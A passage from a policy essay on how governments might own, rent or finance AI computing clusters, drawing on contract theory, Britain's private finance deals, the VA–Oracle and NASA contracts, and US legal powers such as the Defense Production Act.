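| Cost of effort | 5 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Surplus | 3 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The answer switches when the harm reaches about 2.5√*e*. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm grows at a steady or rising rate as effort increases, whereas here it tails off. The comparison still works, because *c* − *b* keeps the shape that the solution needs.)

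The result also depends heavily on λ, which is higher when government employees are harder to replace. With mild harm, in-house provision is better once λ is above about 0.74. For AI clusters, the model predicts that engineers whom the government can't easily replace will work harder at improving the machine, because they can bargain for a reward. That works only if the government can pay it, and civil service pay scales often prevent this.

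*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* criticises the assumption that public managers are easier to replace. It attributes their weak incentives to a lack of control rights and to softer budgets, where managers expect the government to cover overspending. If this is right, a public cluster with a firm budget might do better than the example suggests.

The US national laboratories don't fit either column well. The government reimburses the contractor at Oak Ridge for its costs, so the contractor gains little by sacrificing quality to save money. Hart and colleagues rule out such cost-sharing by assuming that outsiders can't verify costs, but federal officials do check the laboratories' spending, if imperfectly. In this model, a management and operating contract is therefore closer to public employment, and the government should worry less about corner-cutting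 than about the contractor's weak incentive to save money.

### Security, access and continuity

For a cluster, the harm *b*(*e*) would mostly be to security, fair access and continuity of service. An operator can save money by having fewer people watch for intruders or by installing security updates late. It can also give less help to small research groups, which need more support per hour of computing than a large customer, or keep fewer spare parts and delay tests of the backup power supply.

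A good contract can deal with some of this. The buyer can easily measure how many hours a cluster was available and charge a penalty for downtime. Security is much harder to measure, because a badly guarded cluster that nobody has attacked looks the same as a well-guarded one. A cluster for open research might therefore be like the mild case, and one that holds military data or valuable models like the severe one. Hart similarly thinks private provision makes sense for rubbish collection but not for the army, and that the case for it is weak for maximum-security prisons.

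Companies don't necessarily guard clusters worse than governments do. A large cloud company employs more security specialists than most ministries could hire, and it might lose other customers after a serious breach. US intelligence agencies were willing to put top-secret material on Microsoft's isolated system in Iowa. Hart and colleagues also find that competition strengthens the case for contracting when users can judge quality and switch providers. Competition should therefore protect speed and support better than security, because researchers can tell within days whether a cluster is slow but can't tell who has copied its passwords.

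All of this assumes that the government acts in the public interest. Hart and colleagues show that politicians who take bribes will contract out too much, because a company that expects to profit from a contract can offer larger bribes than a public manager with no job security can. Politicians who use public jobs to reward supporters will keep too much in-house. A finished data centre employs few people, so bribery is probably a greater danger for clusters than this use of public jobs.

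### The break-even point between owning and renting

The model leaves out how busy the chips will be, which is the most practical question. An owner pays for a chip all year, even when it is idle, while somebody who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used.

Let *A* be the yearly cost of an owned chip, *p* the rental price per hour and *u* the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which there is work for the chip. Renting costs 8,760 × *u* × *p* a year and owning costs *A*. The two are equal when

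*u* = *A* ÷ (8,760 × *p*).

Above that level of use, owning is cheaper. IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy, cites an estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips costs about $5.7 million to buy and install and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. For the rental price, Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for the newest group of chips. The sum, with an assumed interest rate of 4%, goes like this:

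- Each chip costs $5.7 million ÷ 72, or about $79,200.
- Repaying that over six years with interest takes about $15,100 a year.
- Running costs, at the middle of the range, are $325,000 ÷ 72, or about $4,500 a year.
- The yearly cost *A* is therefore about $19,600.
- Renting the chip for every hour of the year would cost 8,760 × $5.45, or about $47,700.
- The break-even point is 19,600 ÷ 47,700, or 41%.

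On these figures, a government that can keep its chips busy for more than 41% of the year should own them. For comparison, Lux supplies about 80% of the hours that its 500 nodes would provide if they ran continuously.

The inputs are rough. IntuitionLabs also cites an estimate of $3 million to $4 million for the rack, and the middle of that range would lower the break-even point to about 33%. If the running costs leave out $5,000 a chip for engineers and software, adding that amount would raise the break-even point to 52%. Sarı's median mixes several kinds of chip, including a cheap one designed for home computers. The three biggest cloud companies charged between $6.88 and $14.24 per chip-hour in September, according to IntuitionLabs, and even at $6.88 the break-even point would be 33%. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found that prices for a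 single type of chip, the H100, ranged from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour.

The formula also assumes that the government rents by the hour, which is unusual for large amounts of computing. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most customers sign contracts for at least six months, and AI developers often sign for four or five years. Customers with reservations pay for idle hours too, so the comparison with owning no longer depends on utilisation, only on price. An owned chip costs $19,600 a year, or $2.24 for each of the year's 8,760 hours. At a hypothetical price of $3.50 an hour, a reserved chip would cost about 56% more. The customer can leave when the contract ends, but after five years this is worth little, because a chip with a six-year life has only one year left.

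### Ageing chips and uncertain demand

The 41% figure depends on today's rental price lasting six years, but the rent for a given chip normally falls as better ones arrive. The owner is stuck with the old chip, while the renter can pay less for it or move to a new one.

In Sarı's figures, the median rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about 22% a year. If today's rent of $5.45 an hour for a chip fell at the same rate, it would average about $3.20 over six years, and the break-even point would rise to 70%.

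The figures in the table depend heavily on the rent and on how long the chip stays useful. Where a figure is above 100%, renting is cheaper than owning even if the chip runs all the time.

| Rental price | Six-year life | Four-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.45 throughout | 41% | 55% | 69% |
| $5.45, falling 22% a year | 70% | 77% | 87% |
| $2.31 throughout | 97% | 130% | 163% |

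The price in the last row was the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200, a slightly older chip than the GB300, in early March 2026, according to Tunguz, an investor who cites the Ornn price index. Six weeks later the rent was $4.95. A ministry that compared owning with renting in March could have decided to rent, but by the end of April the same comparison would have favored owning.

The same shortage kept old chips valuable. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers renewed at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Until then, many financial analysts had criticised companies for assuming that chips would last six years. SemiAnalysis helps customers find chips to rent, so it has some interest in describing a tight market, but Sarı's posted prices for the newest chips also more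 than doubled in two years. Six years now looks like a reasonable guess for a chip's useful life, though it might not if supply catches up with demand.

Uncertain demand is a further reason to rent. Suppose that a ministry needs 2,000 chips in half of all years and 10,000 in the other half. An owned chip costs $19,600 a year, and a rented one costs $28,000 for a full year at the average price of $3.20 an hour:

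- Owning 10,000 chips costs $196 million a year.
- Renting everything costs 6,000 × $28,000 = $168 million in an average year.
- Owning 2,000 chips and renting the other 8,000 when needed costs $39 million + ½ × 8,000 × $28,000 = $151 million in an average year.

The mixture is cheapest because 2,000 of the chips always have work, well above the 70% break-even point, while the other 8,000 have work only half the time. A ministry that looked at the average utilisation of 60% would have rented everything and paid $17 million a year too much. Each block of chips has to pass the test separately. (If rents stayed at $5.45, the break-even point would be 41%, and the ministry should own all 10,000.)

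The weakness of this plan is that the ministry may need extra chips in the same years as everyone else. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 cloud companies had no chips of any type left to rent by the hour, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A ministry that needed 8,000 more chips that spring probably couldn't have found them. Governments that can't tolerate such a delay, for instance in defence, have a reason to own more chips than the calculation alone would justify. They could recover some of the cost by renting out chips when they are idle.

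### Britain's record with private finance

A government can also let investors pay for a cluster and repay them over time, as Argonne hopes to do with its $6 billion centre. Britain has financed many schools, hospitals and roads this way. Under its Private Finance Initiative (PFI) and the revised version, PF2, investors set up a company that borrows money to build the asset. The public body then pays a yearly charge, usually for 25 to 30 years, that covers the debt, the investors' profit and maintenance. The National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018) counted over 700 such deals. The assets had cost about £60 billion, and the public still owed £199 billion in charges, which cover services as well as debt.

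Private finance cost more than government borrowing. In deals signed since 2013, investors generally expected to earn two to four percentage points more than the government paid to borrow. They also charged for insurance, advisers and lenders' fees. For one group of schools, the National Audit Office found that total payments would be about 40% higher than with government borrowing. A parliamentary committee had earlier put the difference at 70% for a hospital.

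The extra money brought some benefits. Five of the eight departments that answered the question said PFI gave them more certainty about construction costs. Most of those that compared maintenance said PFI buildings were better maintained, because the contract protected the maintenance budget from cuts. HM Treasury's *PFI* (2003) had found that 89% of the 61 projects it examined were on time or early, although the Treasury was judging its own policy. But the auditors' earlier work on hospitals found no sign that services cost less to run, and the education department found that the type of finance made little or no difference to what schools cost to build.

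Departments also often chose PFI because it kept most of the debt out of the main public debt figures. Five of six departments told the auditors that their capital budgets could not otherwise have covered the new investment. The official test of value for money also favoured PFI because it discounted future payments at 6.09% a year, so £100 due in 12 years counted as £49. At 2.5%, roughly the government's borrowing rate when it agreed the schools deal, the same payment would have counted as £74. The Treasury disputes the auditors' criticism of the test.

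The long contracts were also hard to change. Liverpool's council was paying about £4 million a year for Parklands High School, which had no pupils left. The school cost £24 million to build, and the council still had £47 million to pay.

This evidence doesn't prove that PFI was a bad bargain. The 40% figure is based on undiscounted cash payments over about 25 years, covers one group of schools and leaves out the benefits. The auditors said that nobody had good data on the benefits and declined to judge the model as a whole. Seven years later, the Public Accounts Committee's *Government’s use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025) found that there was still no comprehensive evaluation. It also warned that risks the state thinks it has passed to a company can return to the state if the company fails, as they did when the construction firm Carillion collapsed in 2018.

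### Thirty-year deals and six-year chips

A school can be useful for 30 years, but most of the money in a cluster goes on equipment that lasts about six, so a higher interest rate adds proportionally less to the cluster's cost. The auditors calculate that repaying £100 million over 30 years costs £34 million in interest at 2% and £73 million at 4%. Over six years, the same formula gives about £7 million and £14 million. The two extra percentage points therefore add 29% to the total bill for a school but only 7% to the bill for chips.

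Investors in AI clusters want more than two extra percentage points. SemiAnalysis says cloud companies with long contracts usually earn yearly returns in the teens on a project. If a private owner needed a 15% return where a government could borrow at 4%, the yearly capital cost of the GB300 chip would rise 39%, from $15,100 to $20,900. That is about as large a gap as the auditors found for the schools.

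SemiAnalysis also notes that a contract of four or five years removes most of the cloud company's risk that its chips will lose value or stand idle. The customer takes on that risk by promising to pay even if rents fall. High returns could be fair payment for carrying the risk, but a government that signed such a contract could end up paying investors for risk it carries itself. It would do better to borrow the money and buy the chips, unless it badly needs the company's skill or its place in the queue for chips. South Korea's first tenders, by contrast, required investors to carry the state's risk as well as their own, and received no bids.

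In 2003 the British Treasury stopped using the Private Finance Initiative (PFI) for information technology, warning that it was unlikely to give good value where technology changed too fast for anyone to define long-term needs. Accountancy Age's *Treasury rules out PFI for IT* quotes the Treasury's finding that most of the more successful computing deals had been renegotiated after signing to make them more flexible. According to Out-Law News, the Treasury also decided against PFI because running costs mattered more than the initial investment and there was no market of outside investors.

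Those two reasons don't apply to AI clusters. The hardware is by far the largest cost, and banks now lend billions of dollars against it. Fast-changing technology is still a problem, and it makes the incomplete contracts of a PFI deal riskier for chips than for schools.

A government could therefore pay for the parts of a cluster in different ways. Buildings and power supplies last for decades, so private finance for them would at least resemble deals Britain has experience with. The government could buy the chips itself or rent them on short contracts. It would still need the right to alter the building, because a hall designed for today's chips may not have enough power or cooling for their replacements in six years.

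## Dependence on firms for expertise and computing

A short contract protects a government only if the government can replace the supplier when the contract ends. It may be unable to do so because few firms sell what it needs, or because it has too few people who can choose a replacement and make it work.

### Three tests of dependence

A government can test its dependence on a firm by asking whether it could switch to another supplier, do the work itself or do without, and how long each would take. It is dependent if even the quickest replacement would take longer to arrange than it can wait. The table applies this test to a government with a medium-sized cluster. The times are rough estimates, based partly on past handovers and purchases.

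| | Switch supplier | Do the work itself | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Six months to two years | Ten years or more | About six years, on existing machines |
| Cluster operation | Eight months to three years | Eight months if the staff transfer, longer if not | Hours |
| Trained models | Days to months | Weeks with a free model, years to train a leading one | From minutes to years, depending on the use |
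| Skilled staff | Months for each post | Several years to train a specialist | Weeks to months |

Hardly any government could make competitive chips within a decade. A government with working machines would have years to find another supplier, but one that needs a bigger machine every year is much more exposed. Switching from Nvidia to AMD would still leave a government dependent on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips for both.

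Dependence on a firm to operate the cluster is more urgent, because work can stop on the day the firm leaves. Britain needed about eight months to take over its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and the US Department of Energy needed more than three years to change the operator of Los Alamos. Both kept the existing staff, so a government that had to assemble a new team would probably take longer.

If an agency uses a company's model over the internet, the company holds the model's files and can withdraw or change it overnight. An agency with its own cluster can instead download an open-weight model, which is available to anyone, and keep running its copy for as long as it likes. Replacing a model that summarises letters might take days, but replacing one that an agency has tested for medical or military use would take months, because the agency would have to repeat the tests.

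A shortage of skilled staff slows all the other replacements, because an agency without specialists can't easily compare bids from new operators or tell whether another chip would run its programs.

### Pay and departures

The US government can't pay AI specialists nearly as much as companies do. In 2025 the main federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 a year. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times as much, not counting salary. Britain's AI Security Institute has more freedom than most public bodies and has built up a technical staff of more than 100, but it has advertised salaries of no more than about £145,000.

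The national laboratories can pay above the federal scale because their staff work for contractors, but they lose people too. Lockwood, for example, left NERSC, the computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for Microsoft. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he argues that higher pay would not be enough, because good engineers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He adds in his online notes that swings in government budgets drive people away.

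Some of the departures were unrelated to pay. In February 2025, 21 technologists resigned from the former US Digital Service, which the Trump administration had turned into the Department of Government Efficiency. They said they would not help dismantle public services. A few days later the government closed 18F, a group of about 90 specialists who helped agencies build and buy software. An agency that had relied on 18F to check a contractor's work lost that help at once.

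In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government would not design or build the biggest new machines, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). He argued that government and industry have different strengths and should make quick deals that suit both.

This changes little about construction, because companies already build the laboratories' machines, but it matters more for design. If the laboratories stop ordering machines years ahead and only buy what is already on sale, they will need fewer people who understand chips well enough to ask for changes. Officials who make deals quickly also have less time to spot a bad one, so they need more technical knowledge.

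Oak Ridge has kept the expertise to run its machines. Gina Tourassi, who leads its computing directorate, told GovCIO Media that the laboratory leases Lux but operates it and provides the space, power and cooling. The original announcement had left this open. Oak Ridge will still have its engineers when the lease ends, even if the hardware goes back to its owner.

### The smart buyer problem

In *Sharing Power* (1993), the political scientist Donald Kettl argued that competition between government contractors does not protect the public unless the government is a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants, who can supply it and whether it got what it paid for. One of his cases was Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste, in which the Environmental Protection Agency relied on contractors for most of the work and much of the analysis behind its own decisions.

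A government can gradually lose the ability to judge a contractor's work. It contracts out a task, and the people who enjoy doing it follow the work to the contractor. The officials who remain manage paperwork. When the contract comes up for renewal, they no longer know how long the task should take or which of the contractor's difficulties are real, so they accept the contractor's account or pay a consultant to check it.

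Contracting out does not always lead to a loss of expertise. The national laboratories have bought supercomputers for decades and still have people who can evaluate them, although those people work for contractors. The laboratories have kept this skill because they run the machines themselves and buy a new one every few years. An agency that signs one very large contract and then waits ten years does not get that practice.

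### The health-records contract at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the country's largest health systems, with more than 9 million patients. Its staff began writing its records software, VistA, around 1980. Harris (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, that the VA had abandoned three attempts to modernise VistA since 2001. In 2017 the VA decided to buy a commercial system from Cerner instead, partly because the military was installing the same one. It signed the contract, worth up to about $10 billion over ten years, in May 2018 without competitive bidding.

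The first hospital switched to the new system in October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. Users reported problems with safety and reliability, and the department halted almost all further installations in April 2023. By then Oracle had bought Cerner. Thirteen medical centres switched in 2026, bringing the total to 19. The department wants all of its roughly 170 sites to have the system by 2031.

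In August 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) raised the ceiling on its electronic health record contract with Oracle, the most it may spend, to nearly $27 billion. It had first looked at four other vendors and concluded that only Oracle could meet all its needs and that starting again would delay care, according to FedScoop's *$10B VA-Oracle EHRM contract will soon run out of funds and time*. Oracle had asked for an extra $18.5 billion and settled for just under $17 billion, about 8% less, according to FedScoop's *‘I’m not here to declare victory’*. The VA's deputy secretary could not explain to a House committee how the two sides had reached that figure, according to Military Times' *VA said electronic health record modernization would cost $10 billion* (2026).

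The department fails all three tests because it found no other supplier, its own attempts had failed, and a hospital can't go even a day without medical records. VA Secretary Doug Collins said in FedScoop's *Here’s how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (2026), "I don't have an option. This is what we use now."

In 2023 the department tried to protect itself by replacing a five-year term with five one-year terms, so it could leave every year. The new terms also raised the number of performance targets from eight to 22. FedScoop's *A ‘signal’ to government contractors* reports that Oracle executives told Congress the company had later paid a penalty for missing a target on system availability. The penalties gave the department some power over Oracle's performance, but the yearly right to leave gave it little because it had no other system to move to.

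Oracle can reasonably say in its defence that the job grew. The system now has to serve 195,000 people at once instead of 85,000 and connect to about 190 other systems instead of 60. Roughly $4 billion of the increase is for long-term support that the department had planned to take over, according to FedScoop's *Oracle breakdown of VA EHRM contract increase released by House panel*. The department says Oracle does this work better.

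The original price was probably also too low. Collins said the $10 billion was "picked out of the air" and had never covered the whole system. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, estimated that deploying the system would cost $32.7 billion, including the contract and the department's own spending. The department now expects it to cost $37.2 billion, about 14% more, while the contract ceiling has nearly tripled.

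Much of the extra $17 billion may reflect the department's failure to work out in 2018 what it needed, so the sum does not show how much Oracle has overcharged, if it has overcharged at all. The figure of 85,000 users looks like a mistake from the start, because the hospitals surely did not more than double in size in eight years.

Lock-in limits what the US Department of Veterans Affairs can do about the price of its Oracle health record system. In 2022 Oracle's Mike Sicilia, now its co-chief executive, promised the Senate that the system would not exceed the contracted cost. He now says the promise covered only the original scope, and he gave Congress no figure for the costs Oracle had absorbed, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Grills Oracle Over VA Health Record Costs and Patient Safety* (2026). An association of the department's doctors and dentists has asked for an independent comparison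 with other vendors and with a modernised version of VistA, the department's older system. Without one, nobody can tell whether Oracle's price is fair. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, is due to testify on 10 December.

A research cluster should be easier to leave. Most of its jobs last days or weeks, so a group can finish one project and start the next on another machine. Much of the software is open source, including PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building AI models. The hardware also needs replacing after about six years, and the government can hold a competition then. But if an agency uses a cluster to run a permanent service, such as a benefits system built around one company's model, it could have much the same trouble leaving as the VA.

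### NASA and its one working carrier

NASA took more care to avoid depending on one company. After it retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz capsules, and the price rose to about $90 million a seat. In 2014 it hired two American companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that one could fly if the other was late or grounded. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) gives the original contract values as $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. The prices were fixed, so each company would bear its own cost overruns.

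SpaceX's Crew Dragon passed NASA's safety certification in 2020 and has since flown 12 operational missions. NASA pays about $75 million a seat. Boeing's Starliner has flown three times, all of them tests. On the third flight, in June 2024, thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station with two astronauts on board. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts waited until March 2025 to return on a Crew Dragon. Starliner probably won't be certified until 2027, three years before the station is due to close, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing Starliner costly but cheaper for NASA than SpaceX switch, audit says* (2026).

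The fixed prices protected NASA from most of the cost of Starliner's problems, and Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the project. But the protection had limits, even while SpaceX was still a competitor. In 2019 NASA OIG, the agency's internal auditor, questioned $187 million in extra payments that NASA had made to Boeing to speed up the work and reduce delays. NASA needed the flights, so it struggled to hold a late supplier to the agreed price.

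NASA now depends heavily on SpaceX, whose contract has grown to $4.9 billion for at least 15 operational flights, or roughly $330 million per flight including development. Boeing's contract has shrunk to $3.7 billion for the tests and three operational flights, or more than $1.2 billion per operational flight. Even so, the auditors found that relying on SpaceX alone would cost NASA more than keeping Boeing, presumably because NASA has already paid for most of Starliner's development and would have to buy replacement flights.

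The danger of depending on a company became obvious in June 2025, when SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote during a public quarrel with President Trump that the company would immediately start decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. He withdrew the threat within hours. Had he carried it out, NASA would have had no American spacecraft to take crews to the International Space Station, and a few seats on Russia's Soyuz would not have made up for the loss.

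NASA was also a poor judge of what it was buying. According to NASASpaceFlight's *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026), NASA's investigation of the 2024 flight found that "limited-touch" contracting, in which the agency left much of the detail to the company, had deprived it of the knowledge it needed to certify Starliner. The same programme produced Crew Dragon, so light supervision may work well with a capable contractor, but it makes it harder to notice when a contractor is struggling.

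A government that rents AI computing has more choice than NASA, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run large clusters for paying customers, while hardly anyone besides NASA buys flights to a space station. NASA's fixed prices would be harder to copy, because few agencies know what computing they will want in 2030, whereas NASA knew in 2014 that it would need four seats at a time for years.

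### The case for public AI

Some argue that the US government should own more of the technology itself. The fullest version comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research programme at Vanderbilt University, which published Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, in September 2024. By "public AI" they mean data centres, cloud services and models that the government owns and runs, together with rules for private AI companies like those for public utilities. Their case for the public part rests on six premises:

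1. AI will matter greatly for defence and for competition with China, and it may carry catastrophic risks.
2. A few firms dominate chips, cloud computing and models, and firms with little competition overcharge and innovate less.
3. Depending on such firms is dangerous, because they can demand concessions or withhold a service, and their interests abroad may conflict with the country's.
4. Markets invest too little in public goods, including research on AI safety.
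5. A government with its own experts and machines can do this neglected work, and can also judge contractors and bargain with them.
6. The government is able to build all this, as the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the internet show.

They conclude that a public system should exist alongside the private one. They propose rules including a ban on cloud providers also developing models and a duty to serve all customers on equal terms.

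Lockwood answered the paper almost line by line. He thinks its worst fault is the repeated call to hire more AI experts, as if that took only money. He also objects that it treats ordinary defence contracting as the only way for government to work with industry. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have long paid contractors to run national computing centres, and companies such as IBM and HPE to build the machines. He thinks bringing this work inside the federal government would make it slower and more bureaucratic.

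Sitaraman and Pascal's paper neglects the national laboratories. They call a proposed Energy Department AI initiative an important step, but doubt that the $455 million requested for it is enough and object that it would rely partly on private infrastructure. Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, already has much of what they want. The government owns it, sets its purpose and answers to Congress for it. They also argue that public provision would avoid paying for shareholders' profits, but Oak Ridge's operator has no shareholders and earns a fee of less than 1% of what the laboratory spends. Eliminating that fee would save very little. The argument is stronger against renting from cloud companies, which have much larger margins.

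The laboratories are also evidence against Lockwood's own claim that the government can't compete with industry for people, since they recruit and keep enough staff to run some of the world's fastest machines. Perhaps they show that a government can own large computers without employing the operators directly. That would support public ownership but weaken the case for a much larger civil service.

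Lockwood doubts that dependence is as dangerous as the paper claims. He asks when a major technology firm has ever withheld a critical product over a political disagreement, and says he can't picture a successful company doing so. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Musk's refusal to provide Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack in 2022, but Lockwood doesn't see how this undermined US policy, since Musk isn't an agent of the government. The Dragon threat and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models both came after Lockwood wrote. His confidence that no firm would try to cut a government off now looks misplaced, though these cases don't show that firms often do so.

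He is more persuasive about the scale of the task. The government paid for Apollo because nobody could make money by going to the moon, whereas companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. A public developer that tried to match the leading models would have to compete with these companies for chips and people, and its work would stop whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. Safety research is a weaker reason for such an effort than the paper suggests, because much of it requires access to the companies' models rather than a rival built by the state.

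These objections weaken the proposal for a complete public system more than the premises about dependence and bargaining. Those premises support governments owning enough computing, and keeping enough skilled people, to have a real alternative to private firms. The amount they need depends on whether the available remedies work.

### Several suppliers

The Pentagon first tried relying on one cloud company. In July 2018 it invited bids for JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It argued that a single supplier would be simpler and keep military data together. Microsoft won in October 2019. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump had interfered, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and said its needs had changed.

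JWCC, the Pentagon's replacement for the JEDI cloud contract, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The four companies compete for individual orders. The Pentagon took nearly four and a half years to get from the first invitation to bid to a usable contract, largely because JEDI was to have a single winner, which gave the losing bidders a strong reason to sue.

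Under JWCC, companies compete for the Pentagon's new work, but an order already placed with one company can be as hard to move as before. A system built with Amazon's own databases and security tools has to be adapted before it can run at Google, so the other three companies are useful to the team that built it only if somebody has already done that work. NASA's experience with Boeing similarly shows that a second supplier gives little protection until it can do the job.

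### Portable software

A government can make it easier to switch providers by requiring open software and standard file formats. Moving the data is rarely the main obstacle. Ten petabytes, a large research collection, would take about nine days to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and taking it out of the cloud would cost $500,000 at an assumed fee of five cents a gigabyte.

Rewriting programs and getting new security approvals can take much longer. Portable programs may also run more slowly than ones written for a particular chip. A contract could require a yearly rehearsal, in which the government moves one important job to another supplier and records how long it takes. The government would then find a problem like the VA's while there was still time to fix it, and could use the result in the next price negotiation.

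### A smaller public cluster

A small public cluster is useful even to a government that rents most of its computing, because the engineers who run it every day know how often chips fail, what electricity costs and which of a vendor's claims are exaggerated.

Running its own cluster need not be expensive for a government. At the earlier estimate of $19,600 a year for an owned chip, 5,000 chips would cost $98 million a year. Fifty engineers at $300,000 each, including all employment costs, would add $15 million, for a total of $113 million. Renting the same chips all year at an average of $3.20 an hour would cost about $140 million. If the cluster is busy more than about 80% of the time, owning it costs less than renting chips only for the hours they are needed, and the government keeps the skills.

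These skills only partly carry over to the largest machines. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 5,000 chips would be interrupted about every ten hours, and a run on 100,000 chips about every half hour. A team can restart the smaller run by hand, but the larger one needs software that recovers automatically. Engineers who have run only the smaller cluster could still ask a bidder sensible questions about that software.

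### Staff exchanges

A government can also plan for constant turnover, as Lockwood suggests, instead of trying to keep specialists for a whole career. The laboratories do this when they hire young researchers to prepare programs for a new supercomputer, knowing that many will go on to industry. Lockwood also favours sabbaticals and joint appointments, which let people work in government without giving up their other career.

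The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, follows a similar idea. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, and partner companies could lend managers. A newcomer who needs six months to learn an agency's systems would spend a quarter of a two-year term doing so. Short terms therefore suit defined projects better than running a cluster, which needs some staff who remember earlier failures.

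Staff exchanges also create a conflict of interest. An engineer on loan from Microsoft may be the person in the department best able to judge Amazon's bid, but shouldn't judge it because Microsoft competes with Amazon. The department could keep such people away from purchases that affect their employer, though it would still need someone of its own to make the decision.

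## Government power over clusters it does not own

A government that rents its computing is a customer with legal powers that other customers lack. It can require suppliers to fill its orders first, attach conditions to land and permits, write its own purchasing terms, exclude a supplier from public work, or buy shares. In an extreme case, it might try to seize the machines. The US government has recently used or threatened to use most of these powers against AI, chip and steel companies, so this section uses American examples.

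### Priority orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it before its other orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime and can be punished by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The act also protects a company that complies from claims by customers whose orders are delayed. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

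The act covers materials, services and facilities, which is probably broad enough to include time on a cluster. Say that the Pentagon needs 50,000 chips for 90 days, and that every cloud company is full, as in early 2026. A priority order would work like this:

- The Pentagon sends a cloud company a contract with a priority rating.
- The company moves other customers off 50,000 chips, and those customers can't sue it for the delay.
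- The Pentagon pays for 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours. At the rent of $5.45 an hour used earlier, that comes to about $589 million.

A priority order therefore solves a shortage of chips, but the buyer still needs the money to pay for them. The order also doesn't change who owns or runs the cluster. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale.

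The act also lets the government compel companies to provide information. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used it to make companies report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the combined low-precision speed of 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Seizure and the steel mills case

The original Defense Production Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had set the main limit on the president's power to seize a business without such a law.

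In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that the army in Korea would run short of weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and have the companies' own managers keep running them for the government. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Black also rejected the argument that commanding the armed forces allows a president to take private property at home to keep production going.

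Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have mostly followed his explanation. He sorted a president's actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events.
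3. The action goes against what Congress wants. The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with the problem and Truman had not used them.

Suppose a president orders officials to take over a private AI cluster. If Congress had just passed a law allowing it, the order would fall into the first category and probably survive. Some older laws might also help him. One lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders, but it concerns "articles or materials", and computing time may be neither. Another lets him take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but his lawyers would have to persuade a court that a data centre is such a facility.

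If no law authorized the seizure, the president's lawyers would argue for the second category, since Congress has never voted on seizing AI clusters. The owner would argue for the third, because Congress gave presidents a general power to requisition property and then let it lapse, while keeping priority orders as the alternative. I think the owner has the better argument, though a court might hesitate to overrule a president during a war.

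Even a lawful seizure would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. For a cluster like Argonne's planned centre, it would owe at least $6 billion. The government would also need the operator's engineers to keep working, as Truman needed the steel companies' managers to keep running the mills he seized.

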